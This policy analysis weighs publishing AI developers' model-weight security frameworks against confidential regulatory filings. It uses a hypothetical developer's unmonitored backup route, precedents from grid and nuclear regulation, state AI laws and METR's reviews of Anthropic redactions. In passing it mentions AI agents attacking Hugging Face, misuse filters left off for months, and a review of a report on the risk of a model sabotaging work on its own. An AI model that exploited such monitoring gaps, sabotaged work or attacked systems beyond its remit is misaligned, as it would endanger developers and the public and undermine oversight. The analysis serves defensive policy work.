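The account hosted public websites and should not have held any Model Reports. A spokesman quoted in Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) said that the Commission's internal systems were not affected. However, the stolen key also granted rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used those rights, which is good news but is little evidence that the Commission's precautions were adequate. SecurityWeek notes that in February CERT-EU had already reported evidence of an earlier intrusion, which may have exposed details of some staff.

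In both Washington and Brussels, the intruder got in through a product meant to make the network safer. AI companies also depend on such products, and Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. The first copy of Fernhollow's details is therefore already at risk, and a confidential filing creates a second that is probably no better defended against a foreign intelligence service.

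### Why one store is a richer target

A regulator that collects details from several developers also changes what a thief can gain from one break-in. Suppose that a developer's security file is worth 15 to a thief, that an attempt to steal it costs 20, and that half of all attempts succeed. Breaking into one developer just for its file brings an expected gain of 7.5, so the thief doesn't bother. A regulator with files from six developers offers

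0.5 × 6 × 15 = 45

for the same cost of 20. To make the attempt unprofitable again, the regulator would have to cut the thief's chance of success from 50% to about 22%. It therefore needs better security than each of the developers, just to be as unattractive a target for this purpose.

The six filings are probably more useful to a thief together than separately, because a thief who has them all can see which developer has the weakest monitoring and attack that one. The thief would also be free of the uncertainty that can deter attackers, while the developers still believed that uncertainty protected them.

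The Commission's stolen account shows the same problem on an ordinary scale. One key gave access to data relating to the websites of up to 71 clients, including at least 29 EU bodies outside the Commission.

The example exaggerates the danger in one respect. A thief inside a developer's network may be close to the weights, but a thief inside a regulator's network finds only descriptions of how they are protected and still has to break into the developer. Those descriptions are useful mainly to an attacker patient enough to break into both, which in practice means a state.

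Several measures would make a break-in at the regulator less rewarding:

| Measure | What a thief could still find at the regulator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Officials read the file at the developer's office and take no copy | Their notes | They can't easily compare developers or go back to a passage |
| The developer leaves out settings and shows officials a test of the alarm instead | Named controls and the result of the test | Officials must know enough to judge the test |
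| The regulator stores each file offline, with its own key | Probably one file at most | Slower to use |
| The regulator deletes a file once a newer one replaces it | Current files only | Less evidence if a theft comes to light years later |

On-site reading gives the most protection, but it leaves the developer in control of the document. Fernhollow could show officials one version in March and a different one after a theft. Officials could detect the switch by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of the first version, a short code computed from the file that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a word. The file itself could stay in Fernhollow's safe, and a thief who got the fingerprint couldn't use it to reconstruct a long document.

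A regulator loses less than it might seem when a report leaves out settings. An official can check whether the alarm works by watching somebody try to move a large file, so the alarm's 200-gigabyte threshold doesn't need to be stored on a server in Brussels. Regulators also don't need the names of employees who can access the weights, which would tell an attacker whom to bribe.

Gaps are harder to leave out. To make Fernhollow repair its backup service, the regulator has to know about the gap and probably has to keep some record of it until the repair is finished. A short file that it deletes after the repair is much less dangerous than sixteen years of vulnerability assessments.

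### What the grid regulators stopped publishing

The companies that run America's electricity grid must follow security standards enforced by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises. When a company breaks a standard, NERC sends FERC a notice of penalty. Until 2020, NERC also published a redacted version without the company's name.

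In August 2019 the staff of both bodies proposed to publish more by attaching to each notice a public cover letter that named the company, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty. According to Joint Trade Associations (2019), a response from the electricity industry, the details of violations, repairs and vulnerabilities would probably stay exempt from freedom-of-information requests under the plan. In the terms used for Fernhollow, the public would have learned who had a problem and roughly what kind, but nothing at levels 4 or 5.

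The staff admitted in their proposal that naming a company might lead hackers to scan its systems or send its employees phishing emails. The organisations that operate regional grids agreed in their comments (ISO/RTO Council, 2019). They thought the new format might reduce some risks but would create others, and asked for revisions. Utility Dive reported that the trade associations argued openness might have some value for the public but could also benefit "malicious actors". Consumer advocates and state representatives had asked for more information about violations, according to S&P Global (2020).

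In September 2020 the staff reversed their position. NERC would ask FERC to keep each entire filing confidential, and FERC's staff would do so. NERC would also stop publishing the redacted versions. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen called it "a complete 180", according to i360Gov. The change left the public with less information than it had been getting before the proposal to publish more.

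The staff said that the comments they had received "demonstrate" that disclosure endangers the grid. But comments are opinions, and many came from companies that the plan would have embarrassed. The worry is still reasonable because, as in the deterrence game, a weak company becomes a more attractive target once attackers know it is weak, and they could learn this from seeing its name next to a violated standard. The danger depends largely on whether the company has fixed the problem by the time its name is published. The regulators could have withheld each name until then, which would have met most of the security objection and preserved most of the embarrassment.

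Because they dropped the plan before trying it, nobody can compare attacks on named companies before and after publication. Grid companies also lost access to one another's redacted notices, from which they could learn what rules other companies were breaking. Unless NERC shares the same lessons privately, each company now has to learn them from its own mistakes.

### How nuclear regulators withdrew findings and restored a signal

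The record is longer for nuclear plants, because their regulator later reversed some of its secrecy. Until 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a summary of each security inspection finding, with a colour for its significance: green for very low, rising through white and yellow to red. The public could use these summaries to compare one plant with similar ones, according to a background paper, NRC (2008).

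The commission had considered the roadmap argument when it designed this system in about 1999. According to UCS (2008), comments from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the commission found no undue risk in publishing the summaries, and its staff reached the same conclusion when they checked again after the attacks of September 2001.

In August 2004 the commission withdrew the findings anyway. Its announcement referred to concern that people "who wish us harm" might misuse sensitive information (NRC 2004). When Public Citizen asked what act or information had prompted the change, the reply mentioned the threat since September 2001 and the benefit of hindsight, but no particular incident (Tracy 2004). The commission left older results online, saying that their age and later repairs had probably made them less useful to an attacker.

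A change in the test for withholding information probably explains more of the secrecy around nuclear plants than any new fact about terrorists does. According to *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (Borchardt 2008), a paper by the commission's staff, staff withheld information after the 2001 attacks if it would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit". In May 2004 the commissioners told them to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful", a test that almost any fact about a plant's guards passes. The word "necessary" in the state AI laws can also be read strictly or leniently, and the nuclear case shows how much information can be withheld under a lenient reading without any new evidence of danger.

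The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that secrecy protected badly run plants from investors, who had been paying attention to the published ratings. It also suspected that the commissioners wanted to avoid bad press when they resumed force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach a plant's vital equipment. It had no direct evidence of this motive, but the timing is consistent with it, since the exercises resumed in November 2004.

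Within two years the commission's own staff were asking to publish more. After comparing several options in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (Reyes, 2006), they recommended publishing the cover letter of each inspection report, partly because publicity would give plants another reason to improve. If a plant had only a temporary fix for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the letter would stay secret until inspectors had verified a permanent fix.

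Publishing redacted reports would have required about six more full-time employees for some 160 reports a year, and the staff thought the result would be of marginal value. They also noted that waiting for repairs before publishing may not be enough, because a weakness corrected at one plant may still exist, undiscovered, at another. The same problem would arise with Fernhollow's gap if other developers used the same backup product.

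The commission approved the letters in April 2006 and added a colour in 2012:

| Period | What the public could learn about security at one plant |
|---|---|
| Until August 2004 | A summary of each finding, and a colour from green to red |
| August 2004 to April 2006 | Nothing new |
| From April 2006 | Whether inspectors had found deficiencies, and that the plant had corrected them or compensated for them |
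| From July 2012 | Also a colour on the public website: green for very low significance, blue for anything higher |

The blue label is a clever compromise. The NRC announced that all findings above green would appear as blue "regardless of their actual significance level" (NRC, 2012). Readers learn which plant had a more serious problem, but not what the problem was or how serious it was. The commission still withholds the details, according to its inspection reports page.

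Critics thought the public learned too little from the letters. POGO (2008), comments from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called them "meaningless". It pointed out that the plants knew about a force-on-force exercise six to eight months in advance, could choose which guards took part, and told those guards within two or three hours when the attack would come. A good result on such a test may not mean much, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell whether it does. Readers would have the same problem if a regulator announced that Fernhollow had passed its inspection but didn't describe how hard the inspectors had tried.

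### What secrecy did to compliance

There is no good measurement of whether the withdrawal prevented attacks or made plants' security worse. The commission publishes national totals, and those for force-on-force exercises show how little a reader can do with them:

| Period | Exercises | Findings | Findings per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2007 | 66 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 2010 | 24 | 23 | 0.96 |
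| 2015 | 22 | 26 | 1.18 |

The first row comes from UCS, the second from eNews Park Forest and the third from RadWaste Monitor (2016). Security may have got worse or inspectors may have become stricter, but the second is easier to believe because all 26 findings in 2015 were green. In 2010, guards at two plants failed to protect equipment that mock attackers were targeting, and readers can't tell from the totals which plants those were.

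POGO offers two anecdotes in favour of publicity. At the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, mock attackers reached bomb-grade material. Officials introduced temporary measures, but ordered improvements at other sites only after a news magazine reported the failure. After films of sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom plant became public, a manager elsewhere told staff to watch for inattentive guards "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". Both stories are plausible, but POGO campaigns for openness. Both also involved press scandals, and a regulator's routine disclosure might attract much less attention.

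The commission's staff provided better evidence against their own policy, because they had no reason to exaggerate its failings. After 2004 they handled security in separate assessments, letters and meetings to control the information. Borchardt concluded that this had brought little benefit for the effort, and that withholding the information had kept the public from participating effectively in overseeing security.

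Letting companies decide what is sensitive produced odd results here too. In December 2007 the commission publicly asked all plants the same five questions about whether their guards were paying attention. UCS found that of two operators, Exelon published its whole answer, while the Tennessee Valley Authority did not publish even its covering letter. One of them must have misjudged what was safe to publish. Developers that redact their own frameworks under the three state laws may well disagree as widely.

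Access to information doesn't guarantee that a regulator will take it seriously. The commission had inspectors at the plants and full access to their records, but congressional auditors found in 2003 that inspectors often minimised security problems by recording them as "non-cited violations", EHS Today reported. Summaries of findings were still public at the time, so publication hadn't prevented this. The colour ratings published on the website depended on the inspectors' judgement.

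### Who would read the filings

The AI Office has few staff for the range of risks it oversees. Its safety unit had 36 people just before the office gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and about 40 by late September, according to a *New York Times* investigation (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). They deal with every systemic risk from the most capable models, including biological weapons and loss of control, as well as model theft. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

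These figures don't distinguish people who can test a model from people who can judge how well a company guards a data centre, which requires different skills. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists an AI researcher from Oxford and RAND and a specialist from Britain's AI Security Institute among the unit's early recruits. Agence Europe reported that the office can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency and a cybersecurity unit in its own directorate for help with security. That help is valuable, but more people and computers may then handle the filings.

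Reading the security sections wouldn't take many people. If six developers each filed two reports a year and a specialist spent three weeks on each report, the work would take 36 weeks, less than a year's work for one person. Checking on site whether the reports are true would take several times as long. The specialist would be hard to find, because AI companies also want to hire people who have protected large computing clusters against foreign spies.

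The AI Office's early requests for information show that it isn't ignoring weight security. It is harder to know whether the office can judge the answers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought enforcement of the AI Act was weaker than he would like. Voss was speaking after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he was criticizing the Commission's general response to AI, not its handling of weight security.

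The new office under New York's law sits in the Department of Financial Services and can draw on the department's experience with banks' cybersecurity. Many of the controls that protect a bank also protect model weights, including approval by a second employee, hardware keys and monitoring of outbound traffic. The department's examiners are used to reading confidential documents about such controls and asking difficult questions. They will have to learn how AI companies differ from banks, for example in running models on clusters where the weights sit unencrypted. The office has no record to judge yet because the law has not taken effect.

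California and Illinois gave the work to emergency-management agencies, which mainly prepare for disasters such as floods and storms, so an agency's total size is a poor guide to its ability to assess a developer. Both agencies have some relevant experience. California's Office of Emergency Services houses the state's cybersecurity centre, and the Illinois agency has nuclear safety staff used to handling sensitive information about reactors. But neither state regularly receives a confidential account of how developers protect their weights, so even an excellent security team would have nothing to review until something went wrong.

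## What detailed public disclosure offers that confidential reporting does not

The fourth premise of the roadmap argument is that a developer can get the benefits of publication by reporting to a regulator in confidence instead. But even a regulator that is never hacked and employs excellent security engineers is only one reader, and the case for publication depends on what other readers can do. Outside experts can find mistakes, customers, investors and legislators can compare developers, employees can recognise false statements, and other developers can copy good practice. Confidential reporting provides some of these benefits much better than others.

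### Outside experts find mistakes

Experts need at least level 3, which names the controls. They can't do much with "No single person can copy the weights", because it doesn't explain what prevents this. But a security engineer who read that Fernhollow limits outbound traffic from the servers that hold the weights might well ask whether the limit also covers the service that backs those servers up. It doesn't, so an outsider could alert Fernhollow to the gap without seeing its network.

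A thief could ask the same question, but an experienced one would ask it about any developer, whether or not it had published a framework, and wouldn't raise it with Fernhollow.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call transparency about how developers secure unreleased weights "a clear priority". They note that it was unclear whether leading developers used several measures in RAND's catalogue, including insider threat detection and confidential computing. They also argue that policy should often favour publication because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from technology, and governments have limited resources.

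That argument is weaker for weight security than for most subjects. Users notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't tell that an engineer skipped an approval.

The more serious objection is that readers can judge only the design of a defence. Cryptographers can run a published cipher on their own computers and attack it, but nobody outside Fernhollow can check whether its staff follow the two-person rule. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without its misuse filters for eleven months. Nobody could have discovered that by reading a framework, though an inspector with access to the systems might have. Outside experts can still catch a badly designed control that a small team of officials has missed, so they are a useful, though probably modest, addition to inspection.

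### Customers, investors and legislators compare developers

Level 1 is enough for some comparisons. A legislator who wants to know whether developers are protected against foreign spies learns more from Fernhollow's admission that it is not protected than from a full list of its controls. Level 2 helps less because most developers have similar aims. Level 3 would let specialists compare how developers pursue those aims.

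A regulator can compare developers' confidential filings, but it can't share the comparison with customers without publishing something. If it supervised six developers, it could announce that none of them claims to be able to stop a state from stealing their model weights. That might be enough for legislators, who could also ask for a private briefing, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the six.

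Some of these readers have little reason to care about weight theft. A bank that uses Fernhollow's model worries mainly about its own data, and most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. Investors have a stronger interest because the weights are a large part of what they own.

Published statements can also mislead the people comparing them. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use as evidence, gave 14 major developers average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about measures to reduce them. These scores measure how much a developer discloses, so a developer with poor protection can score well by describing it in detail. Comparisons would be fairer if every developer had to name the attackers it can't stop, as Anthropic does voluntarily, but none of the three state laws clearly requires this.

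Publication also lets readers compare a developer's current disclosures with its earlier ones. If a developer dropped a control from a confidential filing, only officials could notice. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that California's law keeps safety commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can still discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. It also complains that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This is a serious defect in a safety standard, but such a statement would be very informative as disclosure. The more likely problem is that a company with weak security publishes something vague.

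### Employees recognise a false statement

A statement only has to be specific enough that it could be false, and level 2 is often sufficient. If one of Fernhollow's engineers can copy the weights without help, that engineer knows that "No single person can copy the weights" is untrue. "We take security seriously" is too vague for anyone to know that it is untrue.

An engineer who knows that a statement is false can do little about it if they would be fired for reporting it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that whistleblower protections in many sectors cover only reports of lawbreaking, and that a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about complying with its framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply.

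The engineer also has to know what the company claimed. A confidential filing may reach only a few lawyers, managers and officials, so the engineer who can copy the weights without anyone's help might never find out that Fernhollow told the AI Office no one could.

But a law could solve this without making the filing public, by requiring Fernhollow to show its security staff the parts that concern their own work. They already know the alarm settings, so they would learn little they could sell to a thief. Anthropic already lets all full-time employees read its unredacted *Roadmap*.

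This arrangement would leave out people outside the company, such as a former employee or a supplier's technician who maintains the backup service. They could contradict a public statement but would not see an internal one. Their legal protection is also incomplete, since California's law does not cover the outside testers who found Fernhollow's gap. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends internal reporting channels for contractors as well as employees, and a ban on retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith.

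### Other developers copy good practice

Level 3 disclosure tells other developers which controls Fernhollow uses, such as hardware keys, and that is enough for them to copy those controls. But it helps them little, because RAND's report already lists most of the controls worth copying. It would help them more to know how Fernhollow gets a second approval at three in the morning without tempting engineers to share passwords, or what its testers tried before they found the backup service. Those details require level 4 or 5 disclosure, and thieves would want them too.

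This benefit is the easiest to get without publication, because the few companies that hold frontier weights can talk in private. Companies outside that group would lose out, including small developers that expect to have valuable weights in a year or two. They would still have RAND's list, but a published framework would also show them which of the listed measures a large company has found practical.

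### Whether the threat of publication speeds up repairs

Supporters of publication also expect it to make companies fix weaknesses. The best-known evidence comes from software makers. In the early 2000s CERT, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gave a software maker 45 days' private notice of a flaw and then published it, whether or not a patch was ready. Other people published flaws immediately, for example on SecurityFocus mailing lists. As a result, some makers worked on a patch before the flaw was public and others worked on one afterwards.

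Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined data from CERT and SecurityFocus to estimate how publishing a flaw affects how soon software makers patch it. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one after the flaw was published as before. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and makers of open-source software were faster than makers of closed-source software.

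Suppose makers would patch half of a group of flaws within 50 days if the flaws stayed private. If the chance of a patch is constant over time and publication multiplies it by 2.5, they would patch half within 20 days.

The result depends on how the researchers adjusted for differences between flaws. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long the flaws in the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 remained unpatched. The raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes companies patch faster, but this does not necessarily contradict the adjusted result. If people tend to report the worst flaws privately, and makers fix the worst flaws first, privately reported flaws will disappear sooner on a simple plot even if publicity speeds up each repair. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but a result that appears only after adjustment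 needs more caution than one visible in the raw data.

The finding also applies only partly to weight security. The study measured what happened after people published flaws, which are level 5, so it isn't evidence that publishing named controls would make Fernhollow repair anything faster. Software makers also feel pressure from customers whose computers are exposed, but Fernhollow's customers wouldn't be exposed in the same way.

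The effect of a deadline may carry over. CERT's threat to publish was credible because it followed through. Fernhollow might doubt a regulator's threat to publish its open gap, because publishing would help thieves. A threat to fine it for missing a repair date would be easier to believe. There is some evidence that this kind of pressure works. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that software makers patched faster when they faced legislative pressure. The patching research supports putting pressure on companies, but doesn't show that the pressure has to come from the public.

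### Who wants what published

Bommasani and colleagues generally recommend publication, with exceptions. They argue that developers are so far from the best balance between transparency and security that they could improve one without harming the other. Meta's "baseline of controls" supports this argument, since Meta could name several controls that thieves already expect, but Fernhollow's alarm threshold is a counterexample. Bommasani and colleagues seem to allow for such cases, because they want specific flaws disclosed carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them.

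They also accept that disclosure to a limited group, such as a government agency or a certified auditor, is sometimes better. In their view, a company risks little by giving the government sensitive commercial information if the government can assure the company of good security. The break-in at CISA's chemical security system casts doubt on whether the government can give that assurance.

Supporters of SB 53 preferred publication to technical rules. Their *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) noted that the bill had developers write, publish and follow their own protocols instead of prescribing specific technical standards. In the press release *What They Are Saying*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, contrasted the bill with the EU's private reporting. The office said California's disclosures would be "more high level" but public, which it thought would bring greater accountability.

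Anthropic has moved towards combining public disclosure with confidential reporting. In 2025 it proposed a public framework with "reasonable redaction protections", which did not include a separate filing on security. In June 2026 it recommended that developers describe their security programme publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. Developers would also tell the agency which categories of weakness their testers had found and how far the repairs had progressed.

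Under that rule Fernhollow could publish only its level 2 sentence, so Anthropic's proposal would require less public detail than Anthropic itself provides. The report on testing is better designed. Fernhollow would tell the agency something like "one route for copying data that our monitoring doesn't cover, repair under way". Someone who hacked the agency would learn that a gap existed, but not that it was in the backup service. Providing information "on request" is weaker, because the agency won't get information it doesn't know to ask for.

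Anthropic also proposes that a public risk report should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. The proposal applies this test to risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, but it would also suit weight security. Fernhollow's level 2 sentence would fail the test while the gap was open, even if it named more controls. Its level 1 sentence would come much closer to passing if the company also admitted that its monitoring was incomplete.

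BSA (2025), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, gave the clearest industry statement of the roadmap argument in an August 2025 letter opposing SB 53. It wrote that publishing detailed information about risk assessments and mitigations "risks creating a roadmap for bad actors to exploit", but didn't mention the bill's redaction clause.

BSA didn't propose confidential reporting as the alternative. It opposed the bill's independent audits, partly because auditors would see confidential information, and recommended internal assessments instead. It also objected to a duty to tell the Attorney General about unauthorised access to weights, arguing that it would cover a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access. By September, legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy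 and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that followed BSA's advice would tell the public and the state little, so the letter supports the first three premises of the roadmap argument but not the fourth.

Other industry letters raised security or disclosure without making this argument:

- SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) warned that California's earlier AI bill would weaken national security, partly by sending users to less safe foreign models.
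- OpenAI (2024) wanted the federal government to handle national security, because states would compete with it for scarce experts.
- AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, predicted that the RAISE Act's paperwork would distract companies from reducing risks and do little or nothing for security.
- Hedger (2025), in *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request*, argued for the trade group NetChoice that making companies describe how they reduce harm is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

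These groups may still think publication is unsafe, because lobbyists choose the arguments they expect to work on a particular bill. BSA made the roadmap argument in California three months after it signed a joint letter, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), that left it out.

In its letter on SB 1047, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended open-weight models by arguing that access to the weights lets people find and patch flaws quickly, but these models have no secret weights to protect.

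### Designs between full publication and a confidential filing

Three compromises could preserve some of the public benefits without handing thieves the details. Applied to Fernhollow's backup service, they look like this:

| Design | What the public would read | Who would know the route |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results instead of methods | "In March, hired testers got some data out of our network, but not a full copy of our weights." | Fernhollow, its testers and perhaps a regulator |
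| Publish after a delay | The whole level 5 sentence a year later, with the date of the repair | Everyone, once it no longer works |
| Share detail among developers | Nothing | Other developers |

Publishing the result in the table instead of the methods would help legislators and investors, and employees could contradict the result if it were false. Publication would be safest after the repair, because before then thieves could learn from it that there is a route to look for.

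Readers also need to know how hard the test was. Suppose that half of developers are strong, and that a demanding test passes 90% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones. A developer that passes is then strong with probability

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If an easy test passes 98% of strong developers and 80% of weak ones, a developer that passes has only a 55% chance of being strong, up from 50% before the test. Fernhollow could show how hard its test was without revealing its defences, for example by publishing the testers' budget, how many weeks they had, and whether they started with an employee's login.

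A weak developer could also hide its failures. If it takes the demanding test four times a year, with a 30% chance of passing each time, it has a 76% chance of passing at least once and could advertise only that result. To prevent this, a regulator could make developers register each test before it begins and publish every result.

**Publication after a delay** suits facts that go out of date. Fernhollow can publish the old test result once it has closed the gap, and its old alarm threshold once it has chosen a substantially different one. Outside experts and small developers would then get detail at levels 4 and 5 that would have been unsafe to publish earlier. Delay suits the address of the Ohio site less well, because Fernhollow will probably still be using the site in ten years.

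The length of the delay is harder to settle. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who decides, on the public's behalf, how long a flaw stays secret while the software's maker works on a patch. Makers in the model tend to patch later than is best for society, so the planner shortens the secrecy period to hurry them. Fernhollow has a similar reason to delay repairs, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. But publishing its gap on a fixed date, repaired or not, would mostly help thieves, because no outsider needs the warning.

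Starting the publication delay only when Fernhollow finishes the repair avoids this. But if developers normally publish each test result after a year unless the gap is still open, thieves can infer from a missing result that a gap is open. A regulator could make missing results rare by ordering developers to finish repairs well before a fixed publication date. It would need to know about the gaps to do so, so delayed publication works best alongside a confidential filing.

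Sharing with other developers makes the most sense if Fernhollow's gap comes from a backup product they also use. An early version of SB 1047 would have had a state body set up confidential forums where developers could share their best risk management practices, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Anthropic's 2026 proposal includes channels for developers to warn the agency and one another about distillation attacks. Those channels could also carry warnings about attempts to steal weights.

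Each additional recipient increases the risk that the warning will leak. If Fernhollow tells five developers and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the repair, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. That risk is probably worth taking if several of them have the same flaw to fix. There is no reason to take it to share the 200-gigabyte threshold, which is useless to other developers because their networks are different.

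Fernhollow may also hesitate to tell its competitors that its testers got in, since the competitors could tell customers. An organiser could remove Fernhollow's name before passing the warning on, but with only six members, the others might well guess which company it came from.

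## Independent checks on what has been redacted

A redaction in Fernhollow's framework may hide a sound defence, an embarrassing gap or nothing important. Readers can't tell which, but an outside reviewer who has seen the full text can. The reviewer can then tell the public something useful about the redacted text without revealing it. Illinois will require large developers to hire such a reviewer from 2028, and Anthropic has already tried this voluntarily.

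### What a reviewer can reveal about a black bar

Two yes-or-no answers are enough to tell the three possibilities apart:

| What Fernhollow removed | Did it have to stay secret? | Would it change a reader's view of the security? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold of an alarm that works | Yes | No |
| The open gap in the backup service | Yes | Yes, for the worse |
| The fact that staff log in with hardware keys | No | No |

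A reviewer who reports only that a redaction was necessary gives readers little reassurance, because it may be just as necessary to hide an open gap as a sound defence. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a redacted passage describes a sound defence, a 25% chance that it describes a gap and a 25% chance that it contains nothing important. If a reliable reviewer reports that the redaction was necessary, readers can rule out "nothing important". The chance of a sound defence rises to 67%, but the chance of a gap also rises, to 33%.

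Readers need to know whether the redacted text would change their view of the security. But a reviewer who said that a particular redaction would change it for the worse would show thieves where to look. It is safer to answer for the whole document, for example: "All six redactions were necessary, and at least one hides a weakness."

### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section that contains the duty to publish and follow a framework, the ban on misleading statements and the redaction clause, so the audit should cover whether the developer's redactions were "necessary".

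The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict notes and copies, forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything, and require confidentiality.

These limits protect long documents better than short facts. Without notes, an auditor couldn't reproduce Fernhollow's whole security plan but could easily remember that the alarm sounds at 200 gigabytes. The limits also make the auditor's work harder, because comparing a framework with a year of access records requires notes. A total ban on them could make the promised access nearly useless.

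If Fernhollow never wrote about the failed test in its framework, the unredacted version won't mention it either. The auditor would have to think to ask for the test results, which show whether the claim "we detect attempts to move them out of our network" is misleading.

The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, the reasons for them and recommendations
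- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

A developer with weak security can pass this audit if it describes its security accurately and follows its own framework. The auditor also needn't report an excessive redaction unless it amounts to a material departure. Publishing the list of people would show a thief who outside the company has read the full documents, so a developer could easily justify redacting the names.

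The developer prepares the public version of the auditor's report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy with "appropriate redactions". Fernhollow could therefore try to redact the auditor's criticism that it had redacted too much. It would struggle to justify this legally, and a summary that omitted the criticism might be misleading. But the Act doesn't give the auditor a right to tell the public that a finding is missing. Legislators could fix this by requiring the developer to publish, unedited, a short verdict from the auditor on the redactions.

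### Which version the state receives

The developer must also send "a copy of the redacted report" to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the hands of those two offices from freedom-of-information requests. There are at least three ways to make sense of this:

- The state receives only the redacted copy. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, read the Act this way. The exemption would then cover full reports that reach officials by another route, such as a lawsuit. The exemption for auditors' notes applies "to the extent" that officials come to possess them, which suggests that legislators had such cases in mind.
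- The state receives the full report. The law firm Cooley tells developers that they must publish a redacted version and "provide the audit report" to the two offices. This would give the exemption an obvious purpose, but it conflicts with the Act's wording, and Cooley may simply have shortened its description.
- The state receives a fuller version if it asks. The Act separately gives both offices access to the report on request, subject to the redactions that the redaction clause permits. This would add little if it only gave them the copy they already had.

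The reading by Levi and colleagues is closest to the text. The third reading explains the request provision better, and there is a reasonable argument for it. Fernhollow may need to hide a passage from thieves but not from officials who can keep it confidential. The Act doesn't require either office to explain which version it expects, though both have time to do so before the first audits.

The difference matters most when an audit finds a weakness. Suppose the auditor discovers that Fernhollow's alarm doesn't cover the backup service and reports it. If the state is entitled only to the redacted copy, the finding will be blacked out for the officials who could press Fernhollow to fix the gap.

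### What METR concluded about Anthropic's redactions

The best examples of outside reviewers judging redactions come from METR's work with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and asked for a public opinion on the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hid anything material to METR's disagreements with the report.

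METR found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, since readers can't otherwise know whether a company has removed text without marking it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted details about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added some information to the public version. A reviewer can thus get a company to redact less before any legal dispute arises.

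METR's second review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, covered five redactions. Anthropic had made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would cost Anthropic something without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it had three reservations:

- Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage at little cost.
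- One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive.
- The label on the public safety redaction should also have mentioned operational security.

The first two reservations would matter more under the state laws, which don't accept commercial sensitivity alone as a ground for redaction. It would also be hard to call a redaction necessary if Anthropic could have released part of the hidden passage with little harm.

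The third reservation suggests that the passage concerned how Anthropic protects itself. The table of contents Anthropic published with the report lists a section on model weight security, but METR didn't say where the passage came from. METR mentioned weight protection only in passing and didn't assess the individual controls.

| METR's review | Redactions it judged | Did it cover weight security? |
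|---|---|---|
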